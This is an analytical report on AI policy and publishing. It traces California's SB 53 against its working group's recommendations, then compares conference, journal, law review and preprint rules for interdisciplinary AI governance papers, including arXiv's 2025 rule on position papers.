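Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

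The table compares the main recommendations with the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Recommendation | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices, security practices and tests before release | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Mostly adopted |
| Disclose sources of training data and how people use the models | No such duty | Left out |
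| Have third parties assess risks | Large developers describe how they use third parties, but need not hire any | Mostly left out |
| Give outside researchers a safe harbour | No such protection | Left out |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees responsible for safety risks, but not contractors | Partly adopted |
| Require developers to report incidents and let users do so, starting with a narrow definition | Developers normally report within 15 days, and the public may report too | Adopted |
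| Do not rely on compute alone, and be wary of thresholds based on company size | Uses compute for all duties and adds revenue for the heavier ones | Largely rejected |
| Make thresholds easy to update or replace | A state department recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them | Partly adopted |

The gap on disclosure of training data is smaller than it looks, because another California law already required some of it.

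Independent auditing came closest to adoption. In July 2025 a committee amended the bill to require annual audits from 2030. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis written for the hearing by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the amendment was meant to carry out the working group's advice on third-party assessment, and that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators had dropped the requirement by September, and a second analysis by the same committee, with the same title, lists its removal among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Legislators had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

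The working group had described its approach as "trust but verify", but California's law relies much more on trust than on verification. The law requires companies to publish their safety commitments and makes it an offence to break them, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

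The law also departed from the report on company size. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that small companies can build influential and risky models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Legislators added the revenue threshold to spare start-ups. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it focused on the most expensive models, yet the law he signed has the same focus.

### Whether the report caused the law

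The best evidence of the report's influence is the law's wording. The law's opening findings credit the working group with "sound principles", then repeat several of them almost word for word. For example, both texts describe transparency as a way to "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". The report lists three key instruments for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The law's version of that sentence omits third-party evaluations, so whoever adapted it must have worked from the report's wording and removed the part that the law no longer supported.

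Another parallel between the report and SB 53 is harder to explain as courtesy. The report proposed three practical criteria for a threshold: how early a developer can know that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider nearly the same criteria, in the same order, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

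The order of events mostly fits too. When Wiener introduced *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) in January 2025, it was only a statement of intent. It said that future safeguards might include the working group's findings, but the group published its first findings two months later. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents were added in July, after the group's final report. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, announced that these duties would codify the group's recommendations.

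But the January text shows that Wiener intended to legislate whatever the group found. His vetoed bill, SB 1047, had already included published safety protocols, whistleblower protection and independent audits. MultiState was surprised by how closely the draft report's principles resembled SB 1047. The resemblance between the report and SB 53 may therefore partly reflect the influence of SB 1047 on both. In February 2025, before the draft report came out, Wiener added whistleblower protection to SB 53, along with a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. That plan came from SB 1047, not from the report, which treated public funding for computing as outside its scope.

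Negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties also shaped the law, leading to its last amendments, according to hearing testimony transcribed by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. Anthropic supported the bill and said it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did.

The people who credited the report also had reasons to do so. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says that the law built on recommendations he had commissioned. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and Newsom had vetoed his previous bill, so presenting the new one as the work of the governor's own experts was good tactics. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* describes the working group as a way to advance the negotiations.

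The report almost certainly supplied some of the law's wording and its tests for revising thresholds. It probably also made a narrower bill easier for Newsom to sign. There is little reason to think California would have had no bill without the report.

The evidence that independent papers influenced policy is weaker. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in July 2023, and the same number later appeared in an executive order by President Biden, in SB 1047 and in SB 53. The paper may have influenced these measures, or all of them may have drawn on the same expert discussions. Longpre and colleagues' idea of a safe harbour for researchers appeared in the California report but not in the law.

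### The International AI Safety Report

Many governments back the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 edition, and a larger group of specialists wrote particular parts. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the text. The independent experts, led by Bengio, have the final say, so governments cannot veto any of it.

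The writers mostly record disagreement by describing the range of expert opinion. For example, they report that some experts find it implausible that humans could lose control of AI, while others take the possibility seriously. This is more informative than a non-endorsement note because readers learn which questions are in dispute. But readers usually do not learn which author holds which view, or whether a nominee's government shares it.

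The California and international reports are not independent of each other. Bommasani, Percy Liang, Deborah Raji and Dawn Song helped write both the California report and the 2025 international edition. Three other authors of that edition, including Bengio, reviewed the California draft.

Both committee analyses in Sacramento also quote the international report directly on a dilemma for policymakers: early action on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The September analysis also lists the report's three categories of risk, which are malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses and dependence on a few companies.

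Roytburg and Miller, who studied co-authorship networks in AI research, argued in 2025 that reports like these neglect bias and fairness. At most, the 2025 international edition underemphasized these topics, since it listed bias among the malfunctions, and privacy and labour among the systemic risks. The criticism fits the 2026 edition better, which concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems and no longer gives bias its own section.

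The same criticism largely applies to the California report. None of its eight principles is about bias, although the report suggests closer scrutiny of models used in decisions about jobs, housing or criminal justice. It also argues that outside evaluators should be diverse because developers often differ from the people AI harms most. The report's explanation of its scope partly answers the criticism, since the governor had asked about frontier models. But a frontier model can also discriminate when an employer uses it to sort job applications, so the request did not require the report to give bias so little attention.

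Even less of the subject made it into the law. SB 53's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", the first two categories in the international report, and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. They do not mention bias, and a biased hiring system would not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators can easily leave out a topic that takes up only a few pages of a long report.

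### What official standing adds and costs

Because a government-commissioned report has official standing, some of its readers have to respond to it. Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both cited the California report as an authority. Anthropic argued that the bill put the report's "trust but verify" approach into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups fairly quoted its warning about thresholds based on company size.

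They also claimed that the working group had warned against the confidential risk summaries that large developers would have to send to a state office. In the passage they quoted, the group said only that developers should be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government kept it secure. Such claims about an official report are easy to check because everyone is arguing about the same text.

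A commission can also improve how a report is produced. The authors answered a fixed request, invited comments from anyone, and explained what they had changed. The organisers of an independent paper could do the same, but nobody expects them to.

The main drawback of a government commission is that researchers have less freedom. The governor chose the working group's leaders, who chose colleagues from three institutions, and the request discouraged them from studying some subjects. The group took no position on any bill, which helped both sides accept the report but left politicians to decide which parts mattered. Legislators could drop the audits and still cite the working group in the law's opening lines. Independent researchers can name the bill they want and say publicly that a weaker one is not enough.

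In a joint statement for the governor's press release, the three leaders wrote that the law "moves us towards" transparency and "trust but verify", but they did not mention the audits.

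## Conferences, journals and law reviews

Governments publish the reports they commission, but researchers who write a paper independently have to choose where to publish it. Machine learning researchers mostly publish in the proceedings of annual conferences, legal scholars in law reviews, and economists and political scientists in peer-reviewed journals. Each venue has rules that suit its field, so a joint paper that follows one venue's rules often breaks another's.

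### The rules compared

NeurIPS and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) each have a track for position papers. FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, invites work from law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computing. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which published the survey by Reuel and colleagues, has no annual deadline.

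In the table, the rows for ICML, NeurIPS and FAccT follow their latest calls for papers. The other rows describe usual practice, which varies between journals and institutes. The conferences' page limits exclude references and appendices.

| Venue | Length | Who reviews | Names hidden | Time to decision | Simultaneous submission | Does publication prevent reuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML position papers, 2026 | 8 pages | Mostly machine learning researchers | Yes | 3 months | No | Yes |
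| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 9 pages | Machine learning researchers, some people from other fields | Yes | 4½ months | No, under the main conference's policy | Yes |
| FAccT, 2027 | 14 pages | Specialists in six areas, including law and policy | Yes | 7 weeks to a first decision, 20 to a final one | No, with some exceptions | Only if the authors choose full publication |
| TMLR | Flexible, often about 12 pages | Machine learning researchers | Yes | A few months | No | Yes |
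| Student-edited law reviews | Often 20,000 words or more, including footnotes | Law students, sometimes advised by professors | Varies | Days to months | Yes | Usually |
| Peer-reviewed policy journals | Often 8,000 to 10,000 words | Academics | Usually | Several months | No | Yes |
| Think-tank reports | No fixed limit | Staff and invited experts | No | Set by the institute | Usually no rule | Usually not, but a journal may object |

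The conferences' rules suit small teams better than megapapers. ICML fixes the author list at the abstract deadline and allows later additions only in exceptional circumstances. FAccT (2026) allows none. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recruited many of its authors after a first round of drafting, and under these rules it would have had to finish recruiting before submission.

A long author list also reduces the number of eligible reviewers. At FAccT, authors must declare conflicts of interest with colleagues at their institutions and with anyone they have worked with in the last two years. For a paper like *Frontier AI Auditing*, with 48 authors, these conflicts could exclude many of the people best qualified to judge it. Together with the page limits, this probably helps explain why the largest proposals come out as preprints or think-tank reports.

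Anonymous review hides authors' interests as well as their names. FAccT tells authors to leave acknowledgements and competing interests out of the version that reviewers see, so a reviewer cannot tell whether a proposal for licensing AI models comes from employees of a company that already expects to get a licence. Readers of the published paper may learn more. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook requires the final version, which is submitted after review, to list funding and outside financial ties from the previous 36 months.

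### Position paper tracks

Until recently, a policy argument had no obvious place at a machine learning conference, because reviewers expected new methods or results. Position paper tracks have separate criteria for such arguments. ICML asks reviewers whether a paper makes a compelling case that deserves more attention, even if they disagree with it. Its suggested topics include copyright, licensing, disclosure rules and the monitoring of AI systems after release. The title must state the position, and the main text must answer at least one credible opposing view.

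ICML also wants a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable". Falsifiability can be awkward for a lawyer. An experiment could refute the claim that a safety test misses most dangerous behaviour, but not the claim that courts ought to hold developers liable. Authors making the second claim would have to explain what kind of argument or consequence should change a reader's mind.

NeurIPS is more open about method and accepts evidence and reasoning from any discipline, although claims about machine learning systems must rest on suitable technical research. Authors can't assume that readers know their subject, so a lawyer has to explain basic doctrine within the nine pages. The track excludes literature reviews. A survey of open problems, such as the one by Reuel and colleagues, would probably not fit either, because its central claim would be hard to state in fewer than three sentences,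 as the call requires.

In its first year, the NeurIPS track accepted 40 papers, about 6% of the nearly 700 submissions and 8% of the 496 considered after withdrawals and early rejections (NeurIPS, 2025). The organisers wanted to give a few papers a lot of attention, and they turned down some excellent ones because the subject needed specialised expertise that might limit discussion. A close analysis of one statute could easily be rejected for that reason, however good it was.

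ICML (2025) included 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers, and the main track accepted 27% of submissions. ICML's fact sheet does not give the number of position papers submitted, so their acceptance rate cannot be compared with another conference's. The main track of ICML (2026) again accepted 27% of submissions (6,552 of 24,661), and that year's fact sheet gives no separate figure for position papers.

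These rates also cover much more than governance. *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), for example, uses the mathematics of data compression to define what makes a task interesting to a learning system. But dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a bibliography of that year's position track, includes a policy argument among the papers chosen for talks. In it, Ruth Elisabeth Appel argues that regulators of generative AI can learn from the regulation of social media.

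For the second year, NeurIPS (2026) planned to bring the track's standards and acceptance rates closer to those of its other tracks. Submissions rose to 969, but many never reached a full review because the track required humans to write substantially all of the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 papers (18%) for breaking this rule and requested proof of compliance by 15 June for another 123.

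The organisers used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which divides a paper into passages and reports the share that appear to contain AI writing. With its default settings, it flagged every passage in 28% of the 2026 position papers. This was true of 2% of a sample of submissions to the evaluations and datasets track, and of none of 204 papers accepted by FAccT in 2025. For its decisions, the position track switched to shorter passages of about 100 words to avoid punishing authors for a few sentences of AI text. In a small test on ten human-written passages, this method flagged none that a language model had only proofread, copy-edited or translated.

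The track rejected a paper on the detector's evidence alone if at least 90% of the text was flagged. If between 80% and 90% was flagged, the track could reject the paper without the usual right of appeal when one of its authors had another submission rejected. A lawyer could therefore lose that right because of a paper that an engineer co-author had submitted with other people.

The conferences' rules on using AI differ enough to make it hard to move a draft from one to another. ICML lets authors write with the help of language models if they take full responsibility for the result. FAccT forbids AI-generated text and requires a statement on AI use even from authors who used none. A team that used AI to turn a legal memo into a position paper could submit it to ICML but might have to rewrite it for FAccT.

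### Why law reviews and machine learning conferences clash

Authors usually send an article to many law reviews at once. The busiest seasons begin around February, when new student editors take over at many journals, and around August. When a journal makes an offer, it sets a deadline, and the author can ask more prestigious journals to decide before then. The author accepts one offer and withdraws the article everywhere else. The student editors then spend months checking whether each footnote supports its sentence.

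ICML forbids authors to submit a paper that is identical or substantially similar to one they have published, had accepted or submitted to another conference or journal. In law, it is normal to submit an article to 20 law reviews at once, but also submitting it to ICML would break this rule.

The conferences' rule against simultaneous submission limits the demand on reviewers, who are scarce. FAccT (2026) sent 933 papers to reviewers and needed three reviews of each, or nearly 2,800, from a pool of 640 people. Some of them stopped responding, and the organisers had to find replacements. If every paper had gone to five such conferences, about 14,000 reviews would have been needed. Law reviews can handle duplicate submissions because each has its own staff of students, who work on the journal as part of their legal training.

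Length limits cause just as much trouble. Eight pages at ICML hold perhaps 6,000 words, less than a third of a typical law review article. Legal scholars need the space because an argument about what the law is depends on authorities. They quote the statute, address contrary cases, and use footnotes for qualifications and smaller disputes. An engineer can usually summarise an experiment in a table and put the details in an appendix, but if a lawyer moves half the precedents there, the main text may look like unsupported opinion.

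ICML allows appendices of any length, but it is risky to put anything a reviewer must accept in a long appendix. Neither FAccT nor the main track of NeurIPS requires reviewers to read appendices. The engineer has the opposite problem at a law review, where the article may need several pages to explain what a language model is before reporting what one did.

Software can also make co-authorship harder. NeurIPS has dropped its Microsoft Word template and accepts only LaTeX in the main track, but lawyers generally write in Word. FAccT accepts both.

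FAccT has also tried to resolve the conflict over reuse. Authors can choose a non-archival submission, which goes through the same review but appears in the proceedings only as a title, author list and abstract, so they can still offer the full article to a law review or a journal. FAccT created this option for researchers in law, policy, the humanities and the social sciences, although most authors have chosen full publication. Reviewers don't know which papers are non-archival, so they can't hold them to a lower standard. Non-archival papers can use Bluebook citations, the standard style in American law reviews.

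The option solves the problem of reuse but not length, because the limit is still 14 pages. Authors also have to make this choice when they register the paper, before they know whether FAccT or any law review will accept it, and they can't change it later.

FAccT's ban on parallel submission is ambiguous about law reviews. It covers papers under review at another "peer-reviewed conference or journal", and most law reviews are not peer-reviewed. Read literally, it may allow a team to submit an article that a student-edited law review is still considering. It clearly does not allow an article that a law review has already accepted, unless an exception applies. A team with an article still under consideration should ask the organisers before submitting.

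### One finding and two audiences

Suppose an engineer and a lawyer finish a project in December 2026. The engineer has tested ten AI models that developers had trained to forget people's home addresses. After an hour of further training on unrelated text, most of the models produced the addresses again. The lawyer concludes that this method does not satisfy a legal duty to delete personal data. The engineer wants machine learning researchers to stop relying on the method, and the lawyer wants judges and regulators to stop accepting it.

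*New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives a submission deadline of 22 January for a conference that starts on 31 July. In 2026, ICML took from 28 January to 30 April to reach its decisions. If it worked at the same speed and kept the same rule on parallel submission, the 2027 decisions would come in late April.

| Time | Conference first | Law review first | Two papers |
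|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Submit to ICML | Finish the long article | Engineer leads a technical paper for ICML |
| February to April | Wait | Send to many law reviews and accept an offer | Lawyer leads a legal article for law reviews |
| Late April | ICML decides | Student editors start on the footnotes | ICML decides |
| August | Send a longer, different article to law reviews | Wait for publication | Present the technical paper; finish editing the legal one |
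| Ruled out | The spring law review season; the same text in a law review | A full conference paper with substantially the same content | Presenting the same contribution as new in both |

Publishing at a conference first suits the engineer, because specialists check the experiment and other researchers hear about it within eight months, while the models are still in use. The lawyer waits until August but can then cite a reviewed experiment, which helps with student editors who cannot judge it themselves. The law review article must go well beyond the conference paper, for example by comparing deletion duties in several statutes, and the lawyer should tell the editors about the earlier publication.

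If ICML rejects the paper, the lawyer could miss both of the year's law review seasons without publishing anything. The obvious next step is NeurIPS, whose 2026 position track took submissions until 6 May and planned to announce decisions on 24 September. On a similar timetable in 2027, the paper would still be under review when the August law review season began. In 2025, the track ran so late that the organisers advised authors to prepare to submit elsewhere before the decisions came out.

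**Publishing in a law review first** suits the lawyer, who gets space for the whole argument and a choice of journals. An offer may come within weeks, but publication often takes another year, and by then the developers may have replaced all ten models. Once a law review has accepted the article, the engineer can't publish substantially the same work at ICML. The engineer can present it at a workshop without published proceedings, which ICML does not count as publication. A workshop reaches the right audience but doesn't give the experiment a thorough technical review.

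Writing two papers can serve both researchers. The technical paper describes the models, the retraining and the tests that rule out other explanations, and covers the legal duty in a paragraph. The legal article summarises the result in a few pages, then discusses what "delete" should mean. Cooper and Lemley did something similar over a longer period, with their 2025 experiments on memorised books and their 2026 legal article.

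A team that splits its work into two papers must make them substantially different. Under the NeurIPS handbook, another archival submission by overlapping authors counts as prior work, and both papers may be rejected if publishing one would make the other too small a step. The handbook calls submitting very similar papers "thin slicing". Two papers also take twice the writing, and each author has less reason to read the other's half closely. If the engineer is busy responding to ICML reviewers, a misunderstanding about what the retraining proved could remain in the legal article.

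A preprint makes the wait for publication less of a problem in all three plans. ICML and NeurIPS let authors post one under their own names during review, although arXiv's computer science section now generally takes position papers only after peer review. SSRN, a preprint site popular with legal scholars, is an alternative. Cooper and Grimmelmann's preprint came out the year before the law review version, so people could use it while the lawsuits it discussed were still at an early stage.

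If the pair had finished in October, they could have sent a 14-page version to FAccT as a non-archival paper by 3 November. A final decision would come on 23 March 2027, in time for the August law review season. The lawyer would get comments from specialists and keep the right to publish the full article. The engineer would get a conference talk and an abstract, which count for little in a field that values the full paper in the proceedings.

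Two papers are the best choice for this finding, because the experiment makes sense without the law and will soon be out of date. If the technical fact were already well known and only its legal meaning were new, a technical paper would add little, and the pair should submit only to law reviews.

### Disciplines at FAccT and AIES

FAccT and AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, are meant for people who work across these boundaries. FAccT received 985 papers in 2026, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325 (33%). The organisers counted the accepted papers by the main focus area that authors had chosen, which shows how much of the programme concerns law and policy.

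| Main focus area at FAccT 2026 | Accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

Law and policy accounts for fewer than one paper in ten, although many of the others probably discuss regulation. An audit of a hiring algorithm, for example, belongs under evaluations even if its purpose is to show that an employer broke the law.

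These figures count subjects, which can differ from authors' training. A team of computer scientists can choose "law and policy", and a law professor can help write an evaluation. Identifying the authors' disciplines would require looking up their degrees or departments, and even that would not show whether lawyers and engineers wrote papers together or presented separate ones at the same conference. The organisers did not publish the number of submissions in each area, so these figures don't show whether law papers were more or less likely to be accepted than technical ones. AIES may have a different mix of subjects.

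FAccT's scope also excludes some AI governance research. It does not accept papers that focus on "purely hypothetical concerns" or lack deep engagement with the social side of computing. A study of how cities buy facial recognition systems clearly qualifies, but a plan for licensing models more dangerous than any yet built might not, even if it came from the mix of disciplines that FAccT wants.

### Who can judge both halves

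Lawyers complain that technical reviewers treat a legal argument as opinion because it has no experiment, while engineers complain that law students accept technical claims they cannot check. Both complaints are plausible given who does the reviewing, but there is little direct evidence of how often these mistakes happen.

The best-documented complaint about the NeurIPS position track is that it was biased against technical papers in 2025. Many people thought so, and the 2026 organisers agreed that the track's reviewers might have been "skewed towards certain kinds of expertise". They also explained that they had rejected many technical papers at the start because these merely argued that everyone should adopt the authors' own method.

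The organisers' main remedy was to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other NeurIPS tracks. This should bring in more people who can check an experiment, but because those tracks are mostly technical, a legal paper could get fewer reviewers who know any law. The organisers therefore also let authors name their paper's main disciplines or methods, to help find suitable reviewers.

In *Soliciting self-nominations for area chairs for the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track*, Lu, Rügamer and Lazar (2026) looked for people from many disciplines to supervise the reviewing. They suggested that candidates have eight to ten peer-reviewed publications, including three to five as last author, and two years' experience of reviewing for a machine learning or related conference. A law professor with 20 articles might meet none of these guidelines, since most law reviews are not peer-reviewed and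 most of their articles have a single author. Lu and colleagues said that many good candidates would not fit the guidelines and gave them space to explain their qualifications, but a lawyer who reads the list may still decide not to apply.

FAccT has a similar but smaller difficulty. It asks reviewers to have reviewed before, either for FAccT or in their own discipline, but many lawyers have had few chances to review in theirs. For the 2026 conference, it matched papers with reviewers using focus areas, reviewers' preferences and the publications listed on their profiles on OpenReview, the website it uses for reviewing. A legal scholar new to OpenReview would have to add their publications before these could be used in matching.

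To combine expertise from different fields, FAccT recruited reviewers and area chairs, who supervise the reviews, from all six of its focus areas. Reviewers discuss each paper before the area chair makes a recommendation, so a lawyer can explain to a computer scientist why a case matters, and the computer scientist can point out that a test doesn't measure what the authors think it does. The ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law goes further by drawing its programme committee from both professions. Mixed panels help only if their members talk to each other, and FAccT's organisers admitted that tight deadlines had left too little time for discussion in 2026 and that some reviews were not detailed enough to be useful.

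Giving authors a chance to answer reviewers matters at least as much. In 2025, the NeurIPS position track replaced the usual written replies with a survey, in which authors could describe planned changes but not discuss them with reviewers. Many found this frustrating. The track brought discussion back in 2026. FAccT introduced a "revise and resubmit" decision that year, which gave authors about three and a half weeks to improve a promising paper. It accepted 216 (71%) of the 304 papers that received this decision, and they made up two-thirds of the final programme. For 2027, it has extended the revision period to just over five weeks. A team can use that time to explain a doctrine or run a missing test, although the figures do not show whether mixed papers benefited more than others.

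Law reviews have fewer safeguards against technical errors. Student editors are good at confirming that a cited paper contains the claim attributed to it, but they generally can't tell whether the experiment in that paper was sound. Some journals consult professors before accepting an article, but these are usually law professors, who may know no more about machine learning than the students do. Authors can add a technical check by asking an independent engineer to review that part of the article, publishing their code and results as Cooper and colleagues did, or submitting the experiment to a conference first.

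Better evidence about technical reviewers may soon be available. In 2026, ICML began publishing the original submission, anonymous reviews and discussion for each accepted paper, and the main track of NeurIPS also makes its reviews public. Researchers could collect the reviews of papers on law and regulation and ask legal scholars how many objections rest on a misunderstanding. The sample would be skewed, because authors can keep reviews of rejected papers private, and bad reviews would have hurt those papers most.

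## Preprints and arXiv's 2025 rule on surveys and position papers

Policy often moves faster than peer review. Reuel and colleagues posted their survey of technical AI governance as a preprint in July 2024, and the journal version came out in April 2025, a month after California's working group published its draft report. If they had published only in the journal, nobody outside their circle could have used the survey while the working group was writing its draft.

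A preprint is also easy to cite and free to read, so an official without access to a university library can open it and a journalist can link to it. Authors can post corrections as new versions while the old ones stay online, so anyone can check the version that was online when a legislator quoted the paper.

The drawback of preprints is that nobody has to check the argument before they are posted. The volunteers who moderate arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, decide whether a submission is scholarly and relevant, but they don't referee it. Even so, one commentator said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* that in computer science and AI, having a paper on arXiv "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment". An official could easily mistake that status for a sign of peer review.

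### What arXiv announced

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that review articles (including surveys) and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. Authors must supply proof, or arXiv will probably reject the paper.

arXiv made the rule because of the volume of submissions. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month because language models had made them quick to write. arXiv described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies" and wanted its volunteers to spend their time on new research. According to The Decoder, it lacked the resources to check quality thoroughly, so it would rely on journals and conferences to do so.

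arXiv also said that this was technically not a change of policy. A reader's comment on Slashdot (2025) quotes the passage: arXiv had never listed either kind of paper as accepted content, and moderators had let them in at their discretion when there were few and they were good. The content rules support this. *Policies for specific content types* includes research articles, theses and lecture notes among the things arXiv usually takes, and opinion pieces, proposals for future research and workshop summaries among those it usually refuses. But Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, call the announcement a de facto change, and for authors it was one. Before, they needed a moderator to like the paper. Now they need an acceptance from somebody else.

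The rule is narrower than some early reports suggested. 404 Media corrected its story, which had given the impression that arXiv would refuse any computer science paper still under review. Research papers don't need prior peer review, even if they are about the social effects of technology. Other subject areas can keep their own practices, although arXiv said they might adopt a similar rule. Filing a survey of AI governance under economics to avoid the rule would probably not work, because moderators can move a paper to the category where they think it belongs.

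Teams that include lawyers may have a further problem, because arXiv might not count acceptance by a student-edited law review as peer review. They would need proof of peer review only if a moderator saw their article as a position paper rather than legal research.

### Whether the rule targets the right papers

Elazar and Antoniak tested arXiv's reasoning. They used a language model to separate review and position papers from other computer science papers, then ran Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS later used, on a sample of titles and abstracts. For 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of the review and position papers and 23.3% of the rest, so arXiv was right that AI writing is more common in review and position papers. But because there are far fewer of these papers, they made up only an estimated 4,800 or so of the year's flagged papers, compared with about 26,800 of other kinds. The rule therefore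 leaves moderators to deal with most AI-written submissions.

An AI-written abstract doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58%. The detector also cannot distinguish a worthless survey from a good one that its authors polished with a chatbot. arXiv's complaint was partly about thin content, and a research paper has a result that a moderator can look for. The two researchers considered this defence of the rule but doubted that it would last, since AI is also getting better at producing ordinary research papers.

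Their other finding matters more for governance research, because the rule affects some subjects far more than others.

| Group of papers | Share classed as review or position papers |
|---|---|
| Safety research (topic label) | 59.7% |
| Computers & Society | 49.2% |
| Artificial intelligence | 15.8% |
| Machine learning | 5.7% |
| Computer vision | 2.4% |

The first row uses a label from OpenAlex, a research database, and may not match what people in the field call AI safety. The other rows are arXiv categories. Elazar and Antoniak warned that Computers & Society could lose half its papers. That figure is an upper limit, because some of those papers had probably passed peer review before their authors posted them, and others could appear on arXiv later, once a journal had accepted them.

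Acceptance may be hard to get, however. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025), which came out in the same month as the rule, compares the volume of surveys to an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic. It calls for stricter review of surveys but also notes that people post them on arXiv partly because few formal venues welcome them. The NeurIPS position track, for example, excludes literature reviews. A good survey can therefore fail arXiv's test for lack of a suitable venue.

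An economist, Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, objects that peer review can filter out the papers that would correct a common mistake. In Kuhle's model, busy readers ask an AI for the majority view in a field. A share s of the papers simply repeats one AI's answer, including its errors. Careful researchers write the rest, and each gets the right answer with probability q. When the AI is wrong, correct papers make up q(1 − s) of the total, so they are in the majority only if:

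s < 1 − 1/(2q)

If careful researchers are right with probability q = 80%, the summary stays correct as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers copy the AI. Kuhle then adds an AI referee that accepts every paper that agrees with it but only a fraction r of those that disagree, which changes this limit to 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)). If the referee accepts half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when nobody has copied it. An open preprint server avoids this filter, and Kuhle argues that arXiv's rule brings it back.

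The argument is weaker for position papers at today's conferences, because the reviewers are mostly people and ICML does not require them to agree with a paper's position. The model also assumes that every question has one right answer, and the question of whether governments should license AI developers may not have one. The model applies better to a survey of what safety tests can detect, where a widely shared error could mislead a regulator.

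Other critics suggested compromises. In *Pre-prints without peer review*, a forum user called root collected reactions from the social network X. One person wanted a separate category for unreviewed surveys and position papers, and another thought acceptance at a workshop should be enough. A third suggested a "pending" status. If citation indexes ignored pending papers, people would have less reason to post surveys just to collect citations. That would suit governance papers well, since an official who needs a paper soon doesn't care when Google Scholar starts counting it. But someone would still have to screen the submissions, and arXiv made the rule because it was short of moderators.

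### The three large papers

The three large papers whose author notes were compared earlier all came out before the rule, so how arXiv would treat them now has to be inferred from its stated criteria.

| Paper | Peer review | Probable result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) | None, according to the report itself | Excluded |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Published as a white paper | Excluded, unless a journal or conference accepted it |
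| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) | Accepted by TMLR | Delayed by about nine months |

A moderator could class the 2020 report as either a survey or a position paper. In either case, under the 2025 rule it would have needed a peer-reviewed venue that accepts very long texts. Organisers who chose informal review instead, as Brundage prefers, could no longer post such a report on arXiv.

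*Frontier AI Regulation* is the clearest case because it argues for particular rules. Its authors could have cut it to conference length, but they would probably have had to drop the appendix on how to define a frontier model or move it where reviewers need not read it. Peer review would also have delayed the debate by months, whereas Howard's criticism appeared four days after OpenAI posted the paper.

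When Bucknall presented the survey by Reuel and colleagues on 20 July 2024, it was not yet on arXiv because it was waiting for a manual review. That fits arXiv's claim that such papers had always depended on a moderator's judgment, although a manual review can have other causes. Today the survey would probably not get through without proof of acceptance. A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that the first filter checks only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides about the papers it flags. The filter would probably flag this survey because its title begins with "Open Problems" and its abstract describes a taxonomy and an "incomplete catalog" of them.

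The rule is less likely to affect papers built around an experiment. Cooper and colleagues could still post their measurements of memorised books before peer review, because these are new results. The rule therefore gives teams a reason to add an experiment to a policy argument, which may improve some papers but add little to others.

### Tighter rules in 2026

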